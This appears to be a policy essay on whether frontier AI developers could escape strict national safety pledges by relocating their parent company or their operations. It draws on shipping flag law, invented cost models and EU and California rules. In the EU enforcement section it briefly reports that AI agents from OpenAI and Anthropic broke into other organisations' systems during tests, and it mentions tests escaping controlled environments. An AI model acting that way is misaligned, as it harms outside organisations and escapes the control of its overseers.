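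The stated motive was digital sovereignty, the wish of European customers not to depend on American companies. Langdock also plans to invest in its own data centre, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Start-up Langdock verlegt Sitz nach Deutschland* (2026). Steiger found in Langdock's data-processing contract that the company still relies mainly on American computing and models, so its legal home has changed more than its operations. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) puts the cost of the move in the millions and calls it highly unusual.

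A developer's nationality can also change when another company buys it. When Google acquired DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind remained a British company with its researchers in London, but its ultimate parent became American. A pledge system would have moved DeepMind from Britain to the United States if it assigned developers by their ultimate parent, but not if it assigned them by place of incorporation.

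AI safety rules do not appear to have driven any of these moves. Manus wanted access to foreign capital and markets, Langdock wanted to reassure European customers, and DeepMind's owners sold to a company with far more money and computing power. Langdock moved its parent into the EU, which has some of the most demanding AI legislation in the world. The move added little regulation, because the AI Act already applied to what Langdock sold to its German customers.

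## What ties a frontier developer to its present home state

A ship on the high seas is outside every state's territory, so if its flag state does nothing, other states can rarely act. A developer's offices and data centres, however, are always on some state's territory. That state can inspect the buildings, cut off the power or prosecute the managers, wherever the company is registered.

(A data centre in orbit would be a partial exception. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it, much as a flag state does over a ship. The engineers would still be on the ground.)

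If Tern, the invented developer with 3,000 employees in state A, converted to a company of state E, state A could therefore still regulate it. State A's power over its territory would let it require outside testing of every large model that people there help to train, and Tern would have to comply. But state A may not have used that power. Its law might cover only companies incorporated there, or state A might have made an international pledge and never turned it into law.

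### How the US government has used its power over Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic thought the order unjustified, but turned both models off for all customers to ensure it complied. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

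A foreign parent company would not have protected Anthropic from this order, because the people who ran the models were in the United States. It might have made things worse, since the parent's managers could have been among the foreigners who lost access. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

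The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, but the two disagreed over how the Pentagon could use the company's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026.

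Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. The judge also blocked an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

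The dispute gave Anthropic a reason to want a different home state. It also gave every American developer some idea of how the government might treat a company that tried to leave.

### Why a full relocation from the United States is unlikely

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could use existing powers to stop a company from leaving, and probably would. Taking AI chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell them, so the government could refuse permission. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Neither step needs a vote in Congress, and a manager who defied either could go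 to prison.

A developer could hardly leave in secret. It would need to move millions of chips and hundreds or thousands of staff, while smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand. Cloud providers, shipping companies and banks that helped would be breaking the law too. If the company left its American chips behind and tried to buy new ones abroad, the US government could pressure the manufacturers, which depend on American equipment and software. Even paying salaries would be difficult, because almost every large international bank does business in the United States and would have to turn the company away.

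Redwood Research expects a fierce political reaction if a frontier developer tried to leave the United States, and compares such a move to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing that it was moving to Canada. Both major US parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. Even a move to an allied country might not be acceptable, since the United States has pressured allies before, for example by using sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran.

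Anton Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, just after Hegseth announced the designation, when some Europeans were suggesting that Anthropic might move to Europe. It concentrates on what a developer would lose by moving. Anthropic alone had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 AI chips coming into use at a 2.2-gigawatt campus, as well as capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data centre deal. EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing programme, had about 57,000 AI chips in total, though the two sets of chips differ in speed. The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" would not open before 2028.

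Moving to London would also have set Anthropic back in raising money from investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and hoped to do so before OpenAI, its main rival. After a move, it would have had to persuade investors again, on a smaller stock exchange, while OpenAI listed in New York.

These arguments are strong, but Redwood Research is too confident about some of the law. It treats moving model weights out of the country as illegal, yet in November 2026 the government removed the export category that had covered them. The government can presumably still restrict a particular model, as it did in June. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Whether model weights qualify is unclear.

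Leicht doubted that a European Anthropic could go on using American computers, because the US government could restrict remote access. The chip rule of November 2026 has strengthened this argument by restricting remote access for Chinese companies. The government would only need to change the list of countries to apply the rule to a developer that had moved its headquarters to Paris.

The researchers could also resign and start again abroad without the old company's models. Redwood Research doubts that they would remember enough to compete. Anthropic is a partial counterexample, because its founders left OpenAI and caught up within a few years. But they did so in California, with American chips and investors.

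### Why a paper relocation needs the home government's consent

Redwood Research and Leicht are both writing about a company that wants to escape American power. A developer looking for a flag of convenience only wants to count under another state's pledge. It can leave its chips in Virginia and its staff in San Francisco and keep using American banks, so most of the obstacles above do not apply.

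The president could probably still block the move, since the new parent would be a foreign company and, as Redwood Research points out, IEEPA can apply to a departure even if no chips move. But a government that wanted to keep the developer under its rules could more easily let the company convert and go on applying the same rules to its offices and data centres.

A relocation on paper therefore reduces a developer's obligations only if its old home government treats foreign-registered developers more leniently than domestic ones. In shipping, by contrast, a Greek owner who registers a ship in the Marshall Islands removes it from Greece's authority at sea.

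A home state might be willing to let a developer leave. Suppose state A has pledged that outside experts will test every large model from the developers it counts as its own, and the next model from one of them, Tern, is six months late because of the tests. State A's government wants the model released but does not want to break its promise publicly. If Tern becomes a company of state E, which has pledged only to publish guidance, state A can report that all its remaining developers comply. It still collects Tern's taxes and can still send inspectors if it becomes worried. The government may even suggest the move, since it lightens the pledge without amending it.

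The United States has tolerated something similar with ships. American owners used Panama's flag to avoid US neutrality law early in the Second World War. During the Cold War, US defence planners classed American-owned ships under the flags of Panama, Liberia and Honduras as under "effective US control" and expected to requisition them in a war. The government could accept the loss of the flag because it believed it could get the ships back. It would have much better grounds for believing the same about a developer whose researchers were all in California.

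A home government would also have reasons to object to a relocation on paper. Federal agencies generally may not award contracts to an American company that has moved its parent abroad in this way, and a foreign parent complicates access to classified work. A president who calls AI leadership a national security imperative would not want OpenAI to become a Bermudian company, even if none of its staff moved. Other governments would also notice the move and might weaken their own pledges in response. These objections are probably enough to prevent a paper relocation today, especially as the United States has made no pledge for a developer to escape. They would be weaker if a strict pledge began to delay models that the government wanted.

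### What each kind of relocation would cost

The model of flag choice added up taxes and fees (*F*), the cost of meeting enforced standards (*S*) and the cost of delay and refusal (*D*). A shipowner pays so little to change flag that the model could ignore the cost of moving, but for a developer it needs another term, *M*:

*C* = *F* + *S* + *D* + *M*

Suppose state A's pledge costs Tern $600 million a year in testing, security and late releases, and state E's would cost $100 million. A paper relocation costs $250 million once, mostly for lawyers and tax advisers, or $50 million a year over five years. A full relocation costs $15 billion once, mainly to replace computing capacity, or $3 billion a year. State E also offers lower taxes to a company that brings its staff. All these numbers are invented, and the table gives them in millions of dollars a year:

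| Annual cost | Stay in A | Paper move, A tolerates it | Paper move, A opposes it | Full relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and fees (*F*) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Enforced standards (*S*) | 600 | 100 | 600 | 100 |
| Delay and refusal (*D*) | 0 | 50 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Moving (*M*) | 0 | 50 | 50 | 3,000 |
| Total (*C*) | 1,100 | 700 | 1,450 | 9,400 |

If state A tolerates the paper move, Tern saves $400 million a year. If state A opposes it, the move costs Tern $350 million a year compared with staying, because inspectors still enforce the old standards and government customers cancel contracts. Tern should therefore move only if it thinks the chance of toleration is above about 47%, though in practice it would ask the government first.

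For the full relocation, *D* is mostly the sales that Tern loses to rivals while it rebuilds its computing capacity. State E's lower taxes and lighter standards would save Tern $700 million a year, but moving costs and lost business would come to $9 billion a year. Those costs would have to fall by more than 92% before the relocation made sense. Even a subsidy from state E that covered the whole $15 billion would not be enough.

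The result changes if the pledge does more than add costs. If state A promised to stop its developers from training more powerful models for several years, *S* would include most of Tern's expected growth. At these prices, a full relocation becomes cheaper than staying once *S* exceeds $8.9 billion a year, which a large developer might well lose under a long pause. But a government that had just ordered a pause would have strong reason to block the chips and the money, and the developer could then no longer leave just by paying *D*.

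The government that a developer wants to leave sets most of *D* for either kind of move, whereas in shipping most of it is set by ports, insurers and customers.

### Moving abroad gradually

A developer can also move abroad by building its new capacity there. Suppose Tern has 10% of its computing capacity outside state A, doubles its total capacity every year and puts 60% of each year's additions abroad. After three years it has eight times as much capacity as before, and 54% of it is abroad, even though Tern hasn't moved any chips out of state A.

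Leicht thinks something like this is the realistic way for American allies to attract developers, and he would welcome a "sizeable minority" of the developers' computing, business and government work in other democracies. He recommends long-term government contracts, investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds, quick permits for data centres and power plants, and low corporate taxes. He also wants host countries to let developers train on copyrighted and personal data at least as freely as in the United States. These offers would loosen some rules, but not the safety rules a national pledge would cover. A state that competes on copyright and tax could later compete on testing, but his proposal doesn't require it.

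Redwood Research expects even gradual moves to provoke a backlash, citing a Biden administration rule that would have made companies keep at least half their computing in the United States. But the government has since dropped that rule, and its November 2026 chip rule exempts companies with American headquarters from licences that others need in Malaysia and several other countries. Current policy therefore seems to encourage American developers to build abroad, provided they stay American. Leicht appears to be right that the framing matters. A new data centre in Norway looks like American expansion, but it would look like desertion if it came with a new headquarters in Oslo.

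Expansion abroad would make a later full relocation cheaper, because *M* falls as the share of computing already abroad grows. It would not end American influence, since the foreign data centres would still need American-designed chips. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026), an opinion piece by a business consultant, puts the American share of frontier computing at roughly three-quarters. American companies also supply about 70% of Europe's cloud market. Toma's main point is that a company can move without moving what it depends on, and that a government can keep its influence by controlling just one critical supply.

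### China's claim to technology developed there

China blocked the sale of the AI agent company Manus to Meta even though Manus had moved to Singapore. Its owners had also dissolved the original Chinese company and set up a new holding structure in Singapore and the Cayman Islands, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026). Chambers' legal analysis, *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, notes that the published decision does not specify which companies, people, data or technology China considered part of the "Manus project".

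China then wrote its approach into its June 2026 investment regulations, which ban companies in sensitive sectors from transferring staff abroad without approval, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* explains that China now claims jurisdiction over cross-border deals based on where the technology originated, regardless of where the company is registered. By contrast, a Chinese-built bulk carrier doesn't stay under Chinese jurisdiction after it joins Liberia's register.

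In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government functions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Other technologies would need a licence. Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain transfers abroad while the government prepares the final rules.

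Under China's draft export controls, a company would need permission to install a model containing restricted technology in a foreign data centre. It could still sell access to the model over the internet, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. Chinese companies that run their own data centres abroad would get simplified licences, and technology that is already public would be exempt. A Chinese developer could therefore expand abroad fairly easily if it kept control, but would find it harder to transfer its unreleased models to a new foreign owner. For developers that often publish their model weights, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, the controls would mainly affect unpublished models and know-how.

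China is thus probably at least as able as the United States to prevent a full relocation, and it is more explicit about relocations that exist only on paper. But it might not count a relocated developer under its own pledge. A government can claim a company when it wants to block a sale and disown it when other states ask about its safety tests. Morgan Lewis notes the reverse problem, that when one government asserts authority over a restructured company, the other treats this as evidence that the company never really left. Both might then claim the same developer.

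Smaller home states have weaker ties with which to hold a developer. If France made a national pledge, it could not normally stop the Paris developer Mistral AI from moving its registered office to Luxembourg, because EU law protects such moves. France could still regulate Mistral's Paris staff, within the limits of EU law. But a full relocation to the United States is far easier than one away from it. Mistral could move to California without losing access to the largest capital market and most of the world's frontier computing, and France has no chip industry comparable to America's with which to discourage the move.

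### Austria's offer to Anthropic

States that want to attract developers do not always offer lax safety rules. During the June 2026 restrictions, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the European Commission to explore the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic in the EU. He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). He did not explain how this would work, and he acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible.

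The offer came from Austria, where the EU's AI Act applies, so it was the opposite of a flag of convenience. Its attraction was a government that would not switch off a product at a few hours' notice. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the letter directly to the loss of access. Two days after reports of the letter appeared, the United States lifted the restrictions, which removed the immediate reason for the offer.

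Pröll's words could describe a European subsidiary, a data centre, an investment or a new parent company. Only a new parent company would make Anthropic European under a rule that assigns a developer to the state where its parent is incorporated. The letter was the kind of public invitation that Leicht had warned against in March. He thought such an invitation would give Anthropic no bargaining power, because the US government knew the company could not leave, and would force Anthropic to reject the idea in public. Anthropic did not immediately reply to a reporter's request for comment on the proposal.

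### Threats to leave and actual departures

Companies have warned for years that regulation will drive AI development elsewhere. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then being drafted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites his remark as an example of resistance to regulation. Within days Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and the company later opened offices in Dublin and Paris. The EU adopted the act in 2024, and OpenAI still sells ChatGPT there.

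Altman threatened to leave a market, not to change OpenAI's home state, though lawmakers can easily confuse the two. A developer that leaves the European market loses its European customers but can keep its researchers and chips in California, so a threat to leave is fairly believable when the market is small. A threat to move the whole company out of the United States is much less believable, for the reasons Redwood Research gives. Redwood concludes that developers can't use relocation as leverage.

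That conclusion assumes that lawmakers know how hard it is to leave. A threat to leave can work even if the company would never carry it out, as long as lawmakers are unsure of that. In the cost example, a legislator who believed that a full relocation would cost Tern $500 million a year instead of $9 billion might weaken the testing law to keep the company. Public estimates of relocation costs are therefore useful to a government, and companies have a reason to keep their own estimates private.

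The same company might more credibly threaten to relocate only on paper, because that would be less expensive than moving its operations. But the home government would lose little except a favourable entry in its pledge report, and it could keep its standards in force by applying them to everyone who develops AI on its territory.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model the choices of companies and regulators as a sequence of moves. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, the company complies or evades. If the company evades, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Finally, the company may withdraw from the market. The sequence can end in four ways: no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. One of their examples of withdrawal is Google, which left China rather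 than accept the country's censorship rules.

A paper relocation fits the model as a kind of evasion. Tern becomes a company of state E, and state A must decide whether to tolerate this or rewrite its law to cover anyone with staff there. The model predicts evasion where governments lack the technical capacity or the political will to close loopholes. For a frontier developer, a lack of will is the more likely problem, because state A can easily find 3,000 researchers in its own cities. A full relocation fits the model less well, because "exit" in the model means giving up a country's customers, and Tern could move to state E and still sell in state A.

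Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that when several countries regulate, governments and companies must balance the risk of arbitrage against the burden of fragmented rules. Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which states insist on their own rules on the issues that matter most to them and cooperate selectively on others. This would leave many differences between national pledges. They also read President Trump's order of January 2025, which rescinded several safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States. If so, most frontier developers already have a lenient home state and would need to look for another only after American rules became stricter.

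They also claim that technology companies have captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of the EU's data protection law. "Prevented" is too strong, because the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. Under the EU law, the country where a company has its main European establishment leads most cross-border cases. Google, Meta and Apple had put their European headquarters in Ireland, largely for tax reasons, so a country of about five million people became the main privacy regulator for much of Silicon Valley. These companies gained a preferred regulator for the whole EU by choosing where to put one headquarters, without moving their American parent companies.

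## Rules that could stop developers choosing a lenient pledging state

If an AI agreement assigned developers to states by a single fact, in the way that EU privacy law relies on a company's main European establishment, developers could arrange that fact to suit themselves. Its drafters could instead write a clause against each of the four causes of the genuine-link rule's failure:

| Cause of failure in shipping | Clause in an AI agreement | Main cost |
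|---|---|---|
| No treaty defined the link | A test with listed factors and weights | Developers can plan around the numbers |
| A missing link had no consequence | The old home state stays responsible for a time, and two states answer jointly in doubtful cases | States answer for companies that they only partly control |
| Other states could not refuse a flag | Other parties may challenge an attribution | Governments can use challenges against rivals |
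| States that gained from open registries opposed stronger rules | Large markets set their own conditions for selling a model | The conditions miss models that nobody sells |

The clauses against the first three causes work only if the lenient states join the agreement. Other states can set conditions for access to their own markets without the lenient states' consent, just as Dutch inspectors can detain a Liberian ship in Rotterdam without asking Liberia.

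### Scoring a developer's ties to each state

Drafters could replace the phrase "genuine link" with four factors: where the senior managers work, where the research staff work, who ultimately controls the company, and where it trains its models. Each factor would be worth a share of 100 points, and a state with more than 50 would become the pledging state.

Tern, the invented developer, has its managers, staff and controlling investors in state A and trains its models in state C. Its paper relocation gave it only a registered address in state E. Suppose 1,200 of its 3,000 employees are researchers. With invented weights, the test gives these results:

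| Factor | Weight | Before the paper relocation | After it | After three more moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | 20 | A | A | E |
| Research staff | 30 | A | A | A |
| Ultimate control | 20 | A | A | E |
| Training compute | 30 | C | C | E |
| Score | 100 | A 70, C 30 | A 70, C 30 | E 70, A 30 |

Relocating only on paper changes nothing, because the place of incorporation has no weight. Opening a token office would change little. An office with six researchers might count as "substantial" business under the *Amto* reading, but it would add only about 0.15 points to state E's score.

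The last column shows how Tern could still beat the test. Ten senior managers move to state E, while all 1,200 researchers stay in state A. The investors sell their voting shares to a fund in E but keep most of the profits. Tern then rents computers in E to train its next model. If these moves cost $20 million, $130 million and $200 million, the total is $350 million. State E's lighter pledge saves Tern $500 million a year, so the moves pay for themselves within a year.

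Tern only has to find the cheapest set of factors whose weights add up to more than 50. Raising the weight of research staff to 60 would help, since the other three factors would then total only 40. But if staff points are based on each state's share of researchers, Tern could get the rest of the points it needs by moving just over 200 researchers to E, or by hiring just over 240 new ones there.

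A minimum for the most important factor would be harder to get around. The agreement could require a state to host at least half of a developer's research staff before becoming its new home state, whatever the state's total score. Tern would then have to move 600 researchers, which is close to a full relocation. But a developer with offices spread over five countries might never qualify for a new home state, even if it had moved for good reasons.

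### Disputes over what to count

Developers can also exploit the definitions. If "research staff" means employees, an affiliate in state E can hire Tern's researchers as contractors and report that it has no research staff in state A. The test would have to count everyone who works on a model, whoever pays them.

Training compute is harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed runs that a developer restarts, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. Their questions concern thresholds but also affect a test of location. Suppose Tern uses 60 units of compute in state C for a model's main training. In state E, it uses 30 units for later training and 110 to generate training data. E has 70% of the training compute if generating data counts, but C has 67% if it doesn't.

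The right weights will also change. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that developers are trying to automate much of their own research. As they succeed, the location of the researchers will matter less and that of the computers more. Weights fixed in a treaty would soon be out of date, so the parties would need a quicker way to change them, such as a technical annex. Legislators may resist this. When California wrote its frontier AI law, it replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust who the law covered with an annual report containing recommendations, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

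An anti-avoidance clause could let a panel ignore any change a developer made mainly to alter its score. The clause follows the abuse-of-rights reading of *Nottebohm* and would probably apply to the ten managers. But a panel would then have to judge developers' motives, and an honest developer could no longer work out its pledging state from the numbers alone.

### Keeping the old home state responsible

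Even if Tern makes the three moves and state E passes the test, the agreement could still count Tern under state A's pledge for a set period. Suppose the moves also cost Tern $50 million a year in lost business. Over five years, Tern would gain $1.9 billion if the switch took effect immediately, but only $400 million if state A's pledge still applied for the first three years. If the pledge applied for four years, Tern would lose $100 million.

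A developer that planned further ahead would still gain, but three or four years is a long time in frontier AI. Tern would probably release several generations of models under the old pledge before it benefited from the new one. Long periods have a precedent in the American tax rule on companies that move abroad, which limits some benefits for ten years.

Continued responsibility also gives a home government a reason to enforce its pledge even when it is happy to see a developer leave. If Tern releases a model without outside testing, that still counts as a failure by state A.

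The rule works much better when a developer relocates only on paper than when it moves entirely. If Tern takes its researchers and computers to state E, state A is responsible for people it can no longer inspect. The agreement could require state A only to use the powers it still has, such as its control over sales and chip exports. This would be similar to the due diligence that the law of the sea expects of flag states.

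### Two states answering for one developer

Space law can already make several states liable for damage from one object. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, the launching states include the state that launches a satellite, a state that pays for the launch and the state whose territory or facility is used. If more than one state qualifies, each is liable for all of the damage. A government therefore can't escape liability by arranging for the launch to take place in another country.

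An AI agreement could make every state with at least 30 points responsible for a developer, and apply the stricter pledge wherever their pledges differ. Tern's three moves would then achieve nothing, because State A would keep 30 points for the researchers who work there and its requirement for outside testing would still apply.

But the same rule would have made state C responsible from the start, merely because it hosted the data centre. Some governments might stop welcoming data centres if hosting one made them responsible for a foreign company's models. A higher threshold would spare them that responsibility, but it would also free state A from it.

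Another weakness of joint responsibility is that each government may wait for the other to act. The agreement could name the state with the most points as the lead regulator and require the other to step in if the lead does nothing within, say, 90 days.

### A right to challenge an attribution

An AI agreement could let states refuse to recognise a developer's pledging state, a right that governments deleted from the draft rule on ships in 1958, but it would also have to determine what happens after a refusal. If state D refuses to accept that Tern belongs to state E, Tern may fall under no pledge. A refusal should therefore return the developer to its previous pledging state.

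If each government decided for itself which state to count Tern under, Japan might choose state A and Brazil state E. A panel could give a single answer, but it would take longer. Tern would benefit from the delay if it were counted under its new state in the meantime, so it should stay under its old one until the panel decides.

### Market rules in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). It therefore covers foreign developers without an attribution rule. If state D is an EU member, Tern's main duties there stay the same when it becomes a company of state E.

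Under the AI Act, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. According to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and gives information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office. The requirement gives the regulator someone it can reach inside the EU, whereas the local representative allowed by the 1986 convention on ship registration was meant to let a foreign company keep a flag.

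The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, require measures against risks and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If Tern had a turnover of $20 billion, it could be fined up to $600 million, more than it saves in a year from state E's lenient pledge.

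The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for GPAI providers, infers that the office expects companies to have appointed a representative by now. Global Relay reports in *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* that more than 30 companies received requests. In July the office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff, or about one for each of those companies, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

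The hardest test so far concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who had already mentioned the power to recall models "in extreme cases". The steps publicly reported so far are requests for information, not fines or recalls. Even so, two American companies have to answer a European regulator, and they would still have to if they set up a new parent company in Bermuda.

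California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those that, together with their affiliates, had annual revenue above $500 million, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025). The definition does not depend on where a developer is incorporated. Counting affiliates' revenue also makes it harder for a developer to avoid these duties by splitting its business into smaller companies, at least if the same people control them all.

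SB 53 requires much less than a strict safety pledge might. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. During drafting, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), and BillTrack50 puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million. A penalty of that size would hardly affect Tern's choice of home state. The law's threshold is based on training compute, so it may also miss some capable models as compute becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do.

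Market rules apply the market's own standards, so they don't make state A or state E keep its pledge. Their effect also depends on the size of the market. Tern would think hard before giving up European customers, but a country of two million people could not expect the same compliance.

### The 2023 proposal to certify states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed using market access to make states supervise their developers properly. An International AI Organization would certify states, not companies, after checking their laws and their ability to enforce them. Participating states would ban imports of products that involved AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to those states.

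In the basic version of the agreement, states would only be asked to write these trade limits into their laws. Trager and colleagues also described a stronger option, in which a state would have to adopt the limits to be certified. Normally a government has to find the political will to punish a state that breaks an agreement, and many would rather leave that to others. Under the stronger option, the limits would apply by default, so states would have to act together to avoid enforcement. Trager and colleagues accepted that this option would probably be harder to launch, and that the departure of a few large markets could reduce it to the basic version or end the agreement.

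Aviation offers a working example. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards, and can restrict all the airlines of a country that fails the check. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when Mexico regained its rating. No airline could lift the restriction by buying better aircraft, so all of them had a reason to press their government to improve its supervision.

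For AI, certification would make a lenient home state less useful. If Tern trained its models in an uncertified state, it would lose customers in every participating market. It is less clear whether the import rule would cover a move made only on paper. One version of the rule depends on where a developer trains a model, so Tern could still train in state C while counting as a company of state E. A broader version covers every state in the supply chain, which might include E if the parent company there owned the model.

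Trager and colleagues recommended a global summit, with agreement on the structure within six months. Summits followed, but governments have not set up a body that certifies states. Harack (2024) still presented the idea as a proposal that March in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*. The leaders' call of September 2026 only asked UN members to explore a new institution.

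National laws may also differ too much to certify easily. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all of the twenty governments regulated the same four functions in similar terms, but disagreed on almost everything else, including which models to cover. Only the European Union and South Korea combined a definition with a numerical threshold. Trager and colleagues had anticipated some of this variety and suggested that the new body could judge what a country's rules achieved, not just their wording.

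### Models that never reach a market

Some ships avoid port inspection by never entering a strict port. A developer can similarly avoid market rules by using a model only inside the company, for example to write code or do research. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether that includes a test that escapes its controlled environment by accident. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this as an open question in the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

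Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, supports this. It exempts a developer's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are not affected. A model that writes most of the code for a public chatbot might well be essential. But the AI Office would first have to learn that the model existed, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warns that developers may not have to report future incidents like OpenAI's.

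California's law is clearer on this point. According to Goodwin (2025), its definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's own use of a model, if that use could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Most of the law's duties depend on the developer's revenue in the previous year, so a heavily funded laboratory with no sales could still avoid them.

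The AI Act covers powerful models whose weights are openly released. A provider can place a model on the market free of charge, and the exemption from appointing a representative does not cover open models that pose systemic risks. But if a developer in state E publishes the weights and has no European customers, office or assets, the Commission would struggle to collect a fine. It can order the developer to withdraw the model, though thousands of people may already have copies.

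Both kinds of model still need chips for training, so the export limits in the 2023 proposal could affect developers that the import limits would miss. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers chips with built-in controls and concludes that the main obstacle is persuading countries to adopt them, not making them work. The best reason to keep a factor test alongside market rules is that it assigns the developer to a state that hosts its researchers or computers and can therefore inspect a model before anyone sells or publishes it.

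### Objections and replies

If states A and E both answer for Tern, both will list the same models in their reports. Such double counting would be a serious error in a climate agreement, because two countries could claim credit for the same tonne of emissions. It matters less for a promise of outside testing, since a model is no less safe when two governments have checked that the test took place. If states instead pledge quantities, such as a limit on total training compute, double counting does matter. They could then divide the total by score, with 70% of Tern's original compute counting for state A and 30% for state C.

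Duplicated work is a more practical problem. Two regulators may ask for different tests of the same risk, or one may demand technical details that the other forbids Tern to export. Marwala recommends mutual recognition of safety standards, which would let one test satisfy both regulators but would not resolve a direct conflict between their laws. Lancieri expects countries with similar interests to form clubs around common rules. A club could agree on tests more easily than 193 states could, but states outside it could still offer lenient pledges.

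A government could dispute which state a developer belongs to in order to damage a foreign competitor. If a Chinese developer moved its managers and researchers to Singapore, the United States might insist that it was still Chinese, and China might do the same to a company that had moved to California. Trager and colleagues worried that the organisation they proposed could be misused politically and that states could use inspections to obtain technical secrets, so they left inspections of the leading companies to those companies' own governments.

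The agreement could limit abusive challenges by requiring a challenger to name the factor in dispute and accept the same test for its own companies. A successful challenge would change only which pledge applied, and wouldn't justify a trade ban. These safeguards depend on a panel that both the United States and China would obey, and neither has shown much willingness to let outsiders decide which country a company belongs to. Small and medium-sized states would probably accept a panel more readily, but they host few frontier developers.

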